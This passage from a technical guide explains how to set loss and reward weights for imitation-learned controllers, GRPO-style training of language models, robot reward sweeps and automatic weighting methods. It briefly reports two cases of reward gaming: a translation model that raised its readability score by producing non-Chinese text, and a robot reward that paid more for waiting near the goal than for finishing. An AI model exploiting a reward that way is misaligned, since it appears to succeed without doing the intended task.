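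A third network was trained with what Bansal and colleagues call imitation dropout, which randomly set the imitation weight to 0 or 1, with equal probability, for each training example. This network collided with the parked vehicle in only 10 percent of the situations and recovered whenever it started off course, but it did worse behind a slow car. In the two most extreme situations, which the network with the halved weight handled better, it tried to overtake and scraped the left edge of the road.

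The average imitation weight under dropout is 0.5, the same as in the network with the halved weight. Averaged over the random choices, the two losses are identical, so they give imitation and safety the same relative priority. The individual training steps differ because, on examples without the imitation terms, the update follows the environment terms alone. This may help training find a different solution. Part of the difference in results may also be chance, as each figure comes from only 20 situations.

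A more direct remedy, which Bansal and colleagues did not test, would be to lower the imitation weight only on artificial examples whose path collides or leaves the road. This would remove the conflict where it arises and keep the full weight on real driving.

### Copying a model predictive controller

Sometimes the expert is a program that uses model predictive control (MPC), which Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues describe in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025). At every time step, the program measures the state of the machine, uses a model to find the lowest-cost sequence of commands over a fixed number of future steps, and applies the first command. The sequence must also respect limits, such as a maximum motor torque. This calculation is often too slow for a fast machine, so engineers train a network to reproduce its results.

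The cost in the MPC program already weights objectives such as accuracy and effort against each other, and the network learns that trade-off by copying the program's commands. The imitation loss adds a second weighting, which determines where the copy can be inaccurate. This second weighting matters because the network often has to be very small to run fast enough, and because the designer can use the program to label any state, including many that the machine will hardly ever reach.

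#### Weighting samples by importance

In *Enhanced Imitation Learning of Model Predictive Control through Importance Weighting*, Izquierdo Gómez, López Gajardo and colleagues (2024) trained a network to copy an MPC program that regulates the output voltage of a power converter. The network has six inputs, ten hidden units and one output, the current that the converter should deliver. They trained it on a million states spread evenly over the operating range. In the weighted version, they weighted each state in proportion to the density of nearby measurements from a real run of the converter.

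The sample weights reduced the network's error on the measured states by a third and raised it by 10 percent over the whole range. On the real converter, the error in the output voltage fell from 0.853 to 0.622, close to the MPC program's 0.594. The two networks differed only in the sample weights used in training, although Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues report the best of several training runs for each. Because each network had a single output, the experiment did not test weights between channels, but it shows the same kind of trade-off between regions of operation.

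In a test that began with no load connected, the weighted network held the no-load voltage less accurately than the unweighted one. The measurements all came from a run with a resistor attached, so states without a load had little weight. Networks trained only on the measurements, without the evenly spread states, did worse still and could not keep the converter within its operating limits.

Frequency is therefore only half of a good sample weight. If the machine visits a state with probability p, and an error there has task sensitivity k and margin d, the expected harm is proportional to

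p × (k / d)²

Weighting by density alone treats k/d as the same everywhere. An emergency stop is rare, but an error during one can do so much harm that the sample should get more weight than an hour of ordinary driving. The designer can multiply the two factors and set a minimum weight so that no permitted state drops out of training.

#### Matching the slope of the expert

In closed loop, both the command and how it changes when the machine is slightly off course matter. Alsmeier and colleagues therefore add a loss term that compares the slope of the network's output (its rate of change with each measured quantity) with the slope of the MPC program's output. They trained two small networks on 350 states of a simulated pendulum that has to balance upright. One used the ordinary squared error. The other weighted that error at 1, the slope term at 3 and a penalty on large parameters at 0.05.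 The second network had a lower average error on the training states and a lower maximum error, and it behaved more like the MPC program in simulation.

The slope term and the parameter penalty came in together, and no other weights were part of the comparison, so it does not isolate either one. But there is a mathematical reason to expect a benefit. Alsmeier and colleagues prove that the network's error in any permitted state is at most

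(L_MPC + L_NN) × δ + ε

where ε is the largest error on the training states, δ is the largest distance from any permitted state to the nearest training state, and the two L's are the steepest slopes of the MPC program and the network. A smoother network that fits the training states more closely has a lower bound, so it needs fewer training states for the same guarantee. The saving can be large, because halving δ takes about 4 times as many states for a machine with two state variables and 64 times as many for one with six. The bound concerns the worst error, which is the relevant one for safety, whereas importance weights improve an average.

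#### Adding time-to-go and safety

*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to imitate an MPC program that swings up a pendulum on a rotating arm as fast as possible. The program could take up to 0.73 seconds to compute each command, while the network took less than a millisecond on a graphics processor. The network outputs the command and the time-to-go, which is the time the MPC program would need to bring the pendulum upright. The loss is a weighted sum of the errors on both outputs and two safety terms. The paper gives no values for these weights and does not compare different ones.

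The MPC program sometimes settles on a slower solution, so two nearly identical states can have very different commands, and a squared error leads the network to average them. To avoid this, the script gives a sample less weight if its time-to-go is longer than that of similar states from other runs. In tests, the trained controller failed more often without these sample weights.

The time-to-go output never moves the motor, but it also shows where the network needs more demonstrations. On a good swing-up, the predicted time should fall by one time step at every step. When it stalls or jumps, the script uses the MPC program to generate new demonstrations from the states around that point. This matched the performance of a standard data-collection method in about a third of the training time and with less than half the data. However, the time-to-go output shares all of the network's hidden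 layers with the command, and the experiments do not measure whether it makes the command less accurate.

Two safety terms keep the command inside limits that depend on the state. A barrier term grows without bound as the command approaches a limit from inside, and a quadratic term penalizes commands beyond the limit. Training with the barrier alone was unstable because the barrier gives no gradient once the command is outside the limit.

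A barrier conflicts with imitation whenever the expert uses the full range of the motor, as a time-optimal controller often does. Suppose the expert's command is exactly at the limit and the network's is lower by a gap g. With weights λ_u on the squared imitation error and λ_b on the barrier, this part of the loss is

λ_u g² − λ_b log g

which is lowest at g = √(λ_b / 2λ_u). If λ_b is 2 percent of λ_u, the network stops 0.1 units short of the limit, and reducing the gap tenfold requires a barrier weight a hundred times lower. The trained network took a median of 1.62 seconds to bring the pendulum upright, compared with 1.35 for the MPC program. De Baecke and colleagues suggest insufficient training or conflicting demonstrations as the cause. The barrier could also have contributed, and training again with a lower λ_b would test that.

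Lowering λ_b would not make the controller unsafe in this design, because a filter in the network's last layer enforces the limits, rather than the safety terms. The filter replaces any command outside the safe range with the nearest one inside it. The imitation error is computed on the filtered command, so when the original command is outside the range, a small change to it does not affect the imitation error. Only the quadratic penalty then moves the original command back towards the safe range, however large the imitation weight is.

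## Set the weights when a controller learns from rewards

A reward weight gives the designer less control than a loss weight. In imitation learning, the loss weight always applies because every labelled output can be compared with the recording in every frame. Reinforcement learning instead depends on how the scores of several attempts compare. If all the attempts get the same score on one component of the reward, that component cannot affect which attempts training reinforces, whatever its weight. A component's influence is roughly its weight multiplied by the spread of its scores between attempts.

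The spread depends on the objective's difficulty. Suppose a reward component is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the controller attempts the same task 16 times. If it succeeds half the time, nearly every set of 16 attempts contains both successes and failures. If it succeeds 1 percent of the time, 85 percent of the sets contain only failures. In those sets, the component provides no training signal, even with a weight ten times as large.

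### How rewards become a training signal

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for training language models on rewards, and its arithmetic is simple enough to work through by hand. Designers of language models use the same kind of weighted sum of rewards as designers of machine controllers, with components such as correctness and brevity. GRPO has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question.
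2. The training script scores each answer on every component, multiplies the scores by the reward weights and adds them up to a total R.
3. The script subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation), is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, with a cap on how far the probabilities can move at once.

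Because of the division, doubling every reward weight changes nothing, and only the ratios matter. But the division also discards information about how far apart the totals are. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, January 2026) shows this with two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first attempt earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second attempt earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is now 1 and the standard deviation 1.41, so the advantages are the same. Training therefore encourages an answer that meets both objectives no more strongly than an answer that meets only one.

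GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, then takes their weighted sum. The first case still gives −0.71 and 0.71, but the second now gives −1.41 and 1.41. Finally, GDPO rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards.

The shared division also distorts the effect of the weights. Suppose one attempt is correct but long, the other is short but wrong, and the weights are 1 for correctness and 0.99 for brevity. The totals are 1 and 0.99, and GRPO converts them to advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. A brevity weight of 0.01 would give the same advantages, because in a group of two any nonzero difference between the totals does. With separate normalisation, the correct answer's advantage before the final rescaling is 0.007 when the brevity weight is 0.99 and 0.70 when it is 0.01. Larger groups soften the effect, but *Question-Specific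 Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a more general problem. When rewards conflict, the standard deviation of their sum can shrink towards zero, and dividing by it amplifies noise.

Separate normalisation does not help in every such case. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages to three attempts that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. With equal weights the advantages are zero, because one reward is 1 exactly when the other is 0, so the normalised scores still cancel. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more broadly that GDPO still combines the rewards before the update, so it remains a form of implicit weighting and is open to the same interference between conflicting gradients.

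### Rewards with a larger spread

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had proposed the same separate normalisation the year before, without the final rescaling, and worked out how strongly each reward influences training under GRPO. For a large group and uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With reward weights included, it is

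w_i σ_i / √(w_1² σ_1² + w_2² σ_2² + …)

where σ_i is the standard deviation of reward i between attempts. If two rewards have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training hardly responds to the first reward. The designer would have to give it a weight of 5 to make the two equal. MO-GRPO does this automatically and brings both correlations to 0.71.

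A reward can vary widely and still carry little information. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a choice among 50 actions, with three noisy scores that reflected the same underlying quality. The noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second score also fell slightly whenever the first rose. GRPO improved the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

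Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With GRPO, the readability reward dominated, and the model raised its readability score by producing text that was not Chinese in 68.7 percent of cases, compared with 14.7 percent before training and 5.6 percent with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language reduced the share to 1.2 percent with GRPO and 0.6 percent with MO-GRPO. In this case, correcting the faulty reward helped more than changing the normalisation.

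Ichihara and colleagues also tried measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and keeping them fixed instead of recomputing them for every group. This prevented the problem nearly as well, which suggests that a sensible scale matters more than the exact method of setting it. Fixed values are also easy to apply to a robot's rewards, but they go out of date when the tasks change.

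Giving rewards equal influence is still a choice of priorities. Ichihara and colleagues trained a Qwen model to follow instructions using two rewards, one for quality and one for how close the answer came to a reference length. GRPO raised the quality score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44, almost where the model had started. Ichihara and colleagues regard this as the right outcome for two conflicting rewards. But a designer willing to give up some control of length for better answers would conclude that the training achieved very little.

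Some GRPO variants make a simpler change and skip dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps totals of 0 and 1 distinct from totals of 0 and 2, but rewards with a larger spread still dominate. Liu and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
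|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

The trained rows are averages over five runs. Without the division, the model learned to call tools about as accurately as with GRPO but never produced the required format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The format signal may also have been too weak. At the initial success rate, about 82 percent of groups of four answers would contain none in the correct format, and in the rest, a format difference of 1 could be outweighed by correctness differences of up to 6. GRPO's division at least enlarges the format signal in groups where the answers are equally correct.

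### Easy rewards and hard rewards

Even with equal spreads, training tends to satisfy the easier objective first. Liu and colleagues trained language models on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the answer to 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) or fewer. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, but under GRPO it started falling again after about 400 steps.

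To test whether weights could correct this, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with four length weights. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam, followed by the share of answers over the length limit. Before this training, the model scored 55.4 percent and exceeded the limit in 85.6 percent of answers.

| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, length paid only if correct | GDPO, length paid only if correct |
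|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2%, 2.5% | 54.4%, 1.5% | 55.5%, 38.3% | 56.0%, 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1%, 2.3% | 53.8%, 0.8% | 56.5%, 43.8% | 57.7%, 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

In the first two columns of results, halving the length weight changed the share of over-length answers by less than one percentage point. The share rose clearly only at 0.25, and it was still below 5 percent there.

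This is partly due to GRPO's arithmetic. When all the answers to a question are wrong, or all are right, their rewards differ only because of length. The length weight then multiplies every difference in the group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, so a weight of 0.25 gives the same signal as a weight of 1. GDPO keeps the weight in such groups, but its results changed almost as little, so there must be another reason. Liu and colleagues point to the difference in difficulty. On most questions, shortening the answer may also reduce accuracy only slightly, in which case any positive weight is enough. Average accuracy over all five mathematics tests stayed between 67.8 and 69.3 percent for every weight.

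The last two columns come from a conditioned reward, which counts one objective only if another is met. Here an answer gets the length reward only if it is also correct, which changes how the four possible results rank.

| Answer | Total with length weight 1 | Total with length weight 0.25 | Total if length counts only when correct, weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
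| Correct and long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the ordinary reward and equal weights, a short wrong answer scores as high as a long correct one. Lowering the weight on length makes the correct answer score higher, but short wrong answers still score higher than long wrong ones. On questions the model cannot solve, training therefore only makes its wrong answers shorter. The conditioned reward gives no training signal on these questions.

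With GDPO and a length weight of 1, conditioning raised AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 percent, but over-length answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 percent. The AIME gain is small, about one and a half of the test's 30 problems, but average accuracy over the five tests also rose, from 68.8 to 70.4 percent, while over-length answers rose from 0.2 to 4.9 percent. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the user minds long answers.

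Liu and colleagues also report that the weights behave more predictably once the length reward is conditioned. The GRPO results support this: over-length answers increase with each change in weight, from 29.2 to 51.2 percent. With GDPO, nearly all of the increase occurs between weights of 1 and 0.75, and accuracy is the same at three of the four weights.

Conditioning has a drawback when the harder objective is rarely met, because the easier reward then becomes just as rare. Kim, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *DECOMPOSER* with a model that turns recorded notes into a music program. The model earns rewards for reproducing the music and for writing readable code, but if the program does not run, a penalty replaces both. An untrained model seldom writes a program that runs, so Kim and colleagues trained it on examples before using rewards.

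### Rewards that the controller has already learned

Normalising each reward separately can give too much influence to an objective that the controller has nearly mastered. Suppose four attempts score 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95 on one reward, and the differences are only noise. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns the best and worst scores into 1.41 and −1.41. If one of the four attempts succeeds for the first time on a harder yes-or-no reward, its normalised score on that reward is 1.73, only slightly higher than the 1.41 produced by noise.

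In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to argue for weights that change during training. SAW weights each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is the reward's standard deviation over the batch divided by its mean. As attempts become uniformly good on one objective, its coefficient falls and the weight moves to the others. SAW can adjust either the raw rewards in GRPO or the normalised ones in GDPO.

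He and colleagues tested all four combinations on tool calling, using two model sizes, and on summarising Reddit posts. Another language model scored the summaries for quality and conciseness, each out of 10.

| Method | Tool calling, 1.5 billion parameters | Tool calling, 3 billion parameters | Summaries, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% | 18.20 |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% | 18.80 |
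| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% | 18.80 |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% | 19.07 |

SAW improved every score, but its gains on tool calling were at most about one percentage point. Each figure is an average of four evaluations, which do not measure how much the result would change if the training were repeated. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model also conflict with the claim that GDPO is consistently better than GRPO. GDPO scored 0.7 points lower than GRPO here, whereas Liu and colleagues had found it 1.7 points higher with a model of the same size, the same training data and an earlier version of the test. Differences this small are a weak basis for choosing between the methods.

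In the training curves, the format reward started to rise quickly only after the correctness reward had levelled off, at 25 to 30 steps, even though matching a format looks easier than calling the right tool with the right arguments. The correctness reward gives partial credit, so attempts earn different scores from the start, while the format reward is all or nothing and the untrained model almost never earned it. A reward's name gives little indication of how easy it is to learn, so a designer has to measure this.

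SAW's rule could be dangerous on a physical machine if applied without further weights. Suppose a car avoids collisions in 99 percent of attempts and completes a difficult merge in 10 percent, with a reward of 1 for each. The coefficients of variation are 0.1 and 3, so SAW would give collision avoidance about 3 percent of the weight, even though the 1 percent of attempts that end in a collision matter most. He and colleagues allow the designer to multiply SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but the priority on collisions would have to be about 30 here just to restore equal weights. The coefficient also depends on where the reward's zero lies. SAW shifts negative rewards upwards by the size of their lowest possible value, so a reward with a very large possible penalty gets a small coefficient and a low weight.

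### Weight sweeps on robots

The experiments with GRPO, GDPO, MO-GRPO and SAW all used language models, except for the 50-action test. Robots usually learn with other algorithms, but those algorithms also depend on differences in reward. Sweeps of reward weights on robots show the same long flat stretches and sudden drops.

*Learning Energy-Efficient Air-Ground Actuation for Hybrid Robots on Stair-Like Terrain* (Li, Bhimwal and colleagues, 2026) trains one network to control the wheels, propeller tilt and thrust of DoubleBee, a robot that balances on two wheels and has two tilting propellers. The propellers use a lot of power, but in simulation the robot never climbed a 6 cm step on its wheels alone. The reward combines progress, posture and useful thrust with a penalty for estimated electrical energy.

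Reducing the energy penalty is much easier than climbing a step, so Li and colleagues first trained the network without the penalty until the robot could climb. Starting from that network, they trained five versions with energy weights of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, and tested them in simulation on 6 cm steps. They give exact figures for three of the weights.

| Energy weight | Energy used in attempts that climbed one step | Attempts that cleared at least one step |
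|---|---|---|
| 0 | 740 J | 52.6% |
| 4 | 658 J | 39.8% |
| 8 | 505 J | 11.8% |

A weight of 4 reduced energy use by 11 percent and successes by about a quarter. The success rate did not change measurably between weights of 4 and 6, but it fell sharply at 8. The energy column excludes failed attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the robot would need about 8.5 attempts per cleared step at a weight of 8, compared with 1.9 at a weight of 0. The heaviest energy penalty could therefore well increase the energy used per success.

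Li and colleagues chose a weight of 4 for the real robot, which then cleared two 6 cm steps in 8 of 10 trials. Their results give some reason to prefer 6, because energy use fell with every increase in the weight and the success rate was about the same. But 4 is further from the collapse, and that margin is useful because each weight had only one training run. They tested only the weight of 4 on the real robot, so the comparison between weights comes from simulation alone.

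The DoubleBee reward also shows that a weight applied at every step counts for more in a longer attempt. A robot that made no progress still collected about 9 points per control step for posture and thrust, or about 5,400 points over a full attempt of 600 steps (12 seconds). Reaching the goal earned a fixed 1,000 points and ended the attempt, so the robot would have scored more by waiting near the goal. Li and colleagues therefore added 9 points to the arrival bonus for every step left in the attempt.

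They also gave the bonus only when the robot was upright, nearly still, at the right height and close to the goal. When they rescored the same attempts by horizontal distance alone, up to 6.3 times as many counted as successes, but in many of the extra ones the robot had fallen over or was still rotating.

Simulated four-legged robots show a similar pattern. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), energy weights of 3 to 4 cut power consumption by more than 30 percent but made the robot's speed slightly less accurate, and training failed with weights above 10. In *LoComposition* (2026), a higher energy weight reduced the energy used per distance travelled but made the robot less able to cross difficult terrain. *LoComposition* used a weight of 0.008, the highest tested that preserved most of that ability. The two papers' weights cannot be compared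 because their rewards measure energy differently.

Giving all rewards the same range can make their weights easier to transfer. *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion* (2024) passes the motion and energy errors through exponential functions, so both rewards lie between 0 and 1. An energy weight of 1 then worked in every experiment. But rewards with the same range can still differ in spread. For example, one may vary only between 0.98 and 1 while the other uses the whole range.

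The total reward is no guide to which weights are best. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes a large sweep, run by AI agents, for a four-legged robot. Raising the two weights on speed tracking to 8 and 4 inflated the total reward to 174.1, even though the speed error worsened to 0.282.

A designer can also train one controller for many reward weights and choose among them later. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (Leng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for a humanoid robot that should follow speed commands but also yield when a person pulls it. The network receives the weights as an input, and training draws new ones for every attempt, so the operator can later change them while the robot is walking. With all the weight on yielding, a pull of about 10 N was enough to lead the real robot,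 while a controller trained without that objective needed more than 25 N. *AMOR* (2025) uses the same idea to tune the weights for fast, demanding movements after training and then transfer them to a physical robot.

The form of the reward can still rule out some compromises. Leng and colleagues' two main rewards are exp(−d²/σ), where d is the difference between the robot's velocity and the target velocity set by the command or the pull. With equal weights, a velocity halfway between the two targets maximises the sum only if the squared distance between the targets is less than 2σ. If they are further apart, the sum has two peaks, and the best controller mostly follows one target. Leng and colleagues report a smooth trade-off as the weights change, but they smoothed the plotted errors, which could hide a sudden switch from one target to the other.

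### A procedure for choosing reward weights

The ratio of two reward weights is at best a trade-off rate between scores. It doesn't directly give the trade-off in joules, falls or metres per second, so the designer needs measurements before, during and after training.

1. Choose a separate measure for each objective, in physical units, with an acceptable limit. Use these measures to compare controllers trained with different weights. If an objective must never give way, it needs a limit or a strict order instead of a weight.
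2. Run the starting controller for a few hundred attempts, with several from each starting situation. Add up each reward component over the whole attempt, and record its mean, its standard deviation between attempts from the same situation, and how often it does not vary at all.
3. If a component hardly ever varies because the controller always fails, give partial credit, start with easier tasks or train on demonstrations first. A higher weight will not help.
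4. Divide each remaining component by its typical standard deviation, then set the weights according to priority. Lower the weight of anything the reward measures poorly. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), for example, has a humanoid copy people in generated videos and gives the hands more weight than the legs, because the hands matter more for the task and the videos show the lower body less accurately.
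5. If success on one objective is worthless without another, pay for it only when the other is met. Check that standing still, giving up early or waiting near the goal does not earn more than finishing the task.
6. Train with widely spaced weights, including zero, from the same starting controller and with several random seeds. Add values between any two weights where a measure changes sharply, and choose one that meets the limits with some distance from the nearest collapse.
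7. Repeat the measurements of spread during training. When a component stops varying because the controller has learned it, lower its weight only if the remaining failures are harmless.
8. Test the chosen weight and at least one neighbouring value on the real machine, since the point of collapse may differ from the one in simulation.

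## Decide whether an algorithm should set the weights

Choosing weights by hand can take a dozen training runs or more. Several algorithms instead adjust the weights during a single run, usually by equalizing some quantity across outputs, such as percentage improvement or gradient length. The choice of quantity then determines which outputs get priority, regardless of which errors do harm when the controller drives a car or moves a gripper.

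### Uncertainty weighting

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, model each output's error as noise with its own variance, which training estimates along with the network's parameters. Apart from constant factors, each output adds

L e^(−s) + s

to the loss, where L is its average squared error and s is a trainable number, the logarithm of the estimated variance. The factor e^(−s) is the output's weight. Without the added s, training could lower the loss simply by shrinking every weight to zero.

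The derivative with respect to s is 1 − L e^(−s), so the weight e^(−s) settles at 1/L, where the derivative is zero. An output with an error of 4 gets a weight of 0.25, and an output with an error of 0.01 gets a weight of 100. Substituting the weight back gives 1 + log L, so training in effect minimises the sum of the logarithms of the errors. Halving any error lowers that sum by 0.69, whether from 4 to 2 or from 0.01 to 0.005. At the solution, lowering one error by 1 percent means raising another by about 1 percent.

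This rule tends to sacrifice outputs with a lot of unavoidable noise. Suppose the squared speed error is 4, and 3.9 of it is unpredictable because human drivers choose different speeds on the same road. The remaining 0.1 might include failures to slow down for pedestrians, but removing all of it lowers the logarithm of the speed error by only 0.025. Reducing the steering error from 0.01 to 0.00975 lowers its logarithm by the same amount. Training would therefore leave all of the avoidable speed error in place if that reduced the steering error slightly further.

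The weight also depends on constants in the loss that are harmless under fixed weights. If a gripper's cross-entropy is 0.70, and 0.69 of that is unavoidable, its weight is about 1.4. Subtracting the unavoidable part, as *Concertina* does, leaves an error of 0.01 and raises the weight to 100.

In one of Kendall and colleagues' tests on street scenes, a network trained only on depth had an error of 0.640 pixels. Joint training reduced this to 0.573 with the best fixed weights they tried and to 0.533 with learned weights. But the fixed weights always summed to 1, while the learned ones had no limit on their sum. Larger weights can act like a higher learning rate, which may account for part of the gain. *GradNorm* (Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues, 2017) found in synthetic tests that weights learned this way grew too fast as the errors fell, and that training started quickly but soon deteriorated.

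The choice of rule can completely reverse the outcome. In *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning*, Murthy, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict eleven chemical properties of molecules. The table shows two of these properties.

| Training | Error in dipole moment | Error in internal energy |
|---|---|---|
| One network per property | 0.07 | 58.8 |
| Equal weights | 0.10 | 137.3 |
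| Uncertainty weighting | 0.41 | 61.5 |

Equal weights sacrificed the energy, and uncertainty weighting sacrificed the dipole moment. Neither result says anything about which property a chemist needs.

### GradNorm

Chen and colleagues' own method, GradNorm, balances gradients. At each step it measures the length of every output's weighted gradient, usually on the last shared layer, and moves the weights so that the length for output i approaches

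(average length) × r_i^α

To find r_i, the script divides the output's current loss by its initial loss, then divides that ratio by its average over all outputs. An output whose loss has fallen proportionally less than average has an r_i above 1 and gets a longer gradient. The designer chooses α, and at α = 0 all gradients have the same length. The weights always sum to the number of outputs, which prevents the runaway growth seen with uncertainty weighting.

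If two outputs still have 20 and 60 percent of their initial losses, r_i is 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second. With α at 1.5, the slower output gets a gradient 5.2 times as large. GradNorm therefore tends to sacrifice the output that learns quickly. It also favours an output with large unavoidable noise, because that output's loss can never fall far. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* draws the same contrast with uncertainty weighting, noting that GradNorm ignores the noise and balances the pace of learning.

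The initial loss is a poor reference point if the targets are not centred on zero. Suppose a car's speed averages 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 4, and the untrained network predicts zero for both speed and steering. The squared speed error starts at 116. Learning to predict a constant 10 m/s cuts it to 16, or 14 percent of the initial value. Steering already averages zero, so predicting its mean leaves its loss unchanged. With α at 1.5, steering's target gradient is then about 20 times as long as speed's, although the network has learned nothing about the road. Subtracting each target's mean before training avoids this.

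### MGDA and PCGrad

The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Sener and Koltun adapted to large neural networks, looks for the shortest weighted average of the outputs' gradients, using weights that are never negative and sum to 1. If the shortest average has length zero, the weighted gradients cancel and training of the shared parameters stops. Otherwise, a small enough step against it improves every output. For two outputs, the weight on the first gradient is

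(g_2 − g_1) · g_2 / ‖g_1 − g_2‖²

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the gradients are perpendicular and have lengths of 10 and 1, this gives weights of 1/101 and 100/101. The weighted gradients then have lengths of 0.10 and 0.99, so the output with the larger gradient has a tenth of the other's influence. Both losses fall at the same absolute rate, whereas with equal weights the first would fall 100 times as fast.

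MGDA therefore tends to sacrifice the output with the largest gradient, which is often the one with the most left to learn. If one output reaches its own optimum, its gradient becomes zero and it gets all the weight. The shared parameters then stop changing, however large the other errors are.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced PCGrad, which changes the losses' gradients only when they conflict, meaning they are more than 90 degrees apart. It removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, then adds the results. Suppose the gradients have lengths of 10 and 1 and are 120 degrees apart. A plain sum would lower the first loss at a rate of 95 and raise the second at a rate of 4. PCGrad lowers both, at rates of 75 and 0.75, the same as using weights of 1.05 and 6 for that step. The output with the smaller gradient no longer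 gets worse, but it still improves far more slowly, so PCGrad tends to sacrifice the same output as equal weights, though less severely.

If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both completely. In the one-parameter example at the start, where the steering gradient was 0.4 and the speed gradient −0.8, the parameter would stop moving at once. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that training ends either at the lowest summed loss or at such a point of exact opposition. They expect random differences between batches to prevent the second outcome in practice. With three or more outputs, the result also depends on the order in which PCGrad compares the gradients, so it randomizes the order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this randomness matters for good results, which suggests that removing the conflicting part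 is not always right.

The effect of doubling an output's written weight to give it priority depends on which of these methods the designer uses.

| Method | Output it tends to sacrifice | Effect of doubling an output's written weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty weighting | The one with the most unavoidable noise | None, once s has adjusted |
| GradNorm | The one that learns fastest | None, once the weights have adjusted |
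| MGDA | The one with the largest gradient | Can reduce that output's influence |
| PCGrad | The one with the smallest gradient | Increases that output's influence |

In the perpendicular example, doubling the first loss under MGDA raises its gradient to 20 and cuts its weight to 1/401, which halves its influence. To prioritize an output under uncertainty weighting, the designer has to multiply its whole term by p, giving p(L e^(−s) + s), so that the weight settles at p/L. If p is 2, a 1 percent change in that output's error counts as much as a 2 percent change in the error of an output whose p is 1.

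### Automatic weights against tuned fixed weights

By 2022 most papers on automatic methods reported that the methods beat a weighted sum. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tested this by training models to translate English into French (41 million examples) and Chinese (26 million). For the weighted sum, they varied the share of French in the training data from 10 to 90 percent, which has the same average effect as varying a loss weight. They compared the resulting front with GradNorm, MGDA, PCGrad and two other methods. They trained all models with the same batch size and number of steps, and tuned every method's learning rate on the same grid.

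None of the automatic methods improved on the front traced by fixed weights. In most runs, the automatic weights barely changed during training. The methods reached different points on the front, so their ranking depended on how much each language counted. MGDA ranked above GradNorm and PCGrad when French counted for 90 percent, and below both when the languages counted equally.

Every method was trained for the same number of steps, which favoured the automatic methods because many of them compute a separate gradient for each output and so take longer per step. MGDA ran at 4.8 training steps per second, compared with 11.5 for fixed weights. Xin and colleagues found that a model four times as deep, trained with fixed weights, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved the whole front. However, the experiment also favoured fixed weights by trying a range of them. Some matched each automatic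 method, but a designer who can do only one run does not know which ones to choose.

Xin and colleagues also suggest that poorly tuned baselines could explain the earlier claims, because they can make a new method look better than it is. If a researcher tries only three learning rates, each ten times the last, the choice of those three changes the best result six to seven times as much as the random seed does.

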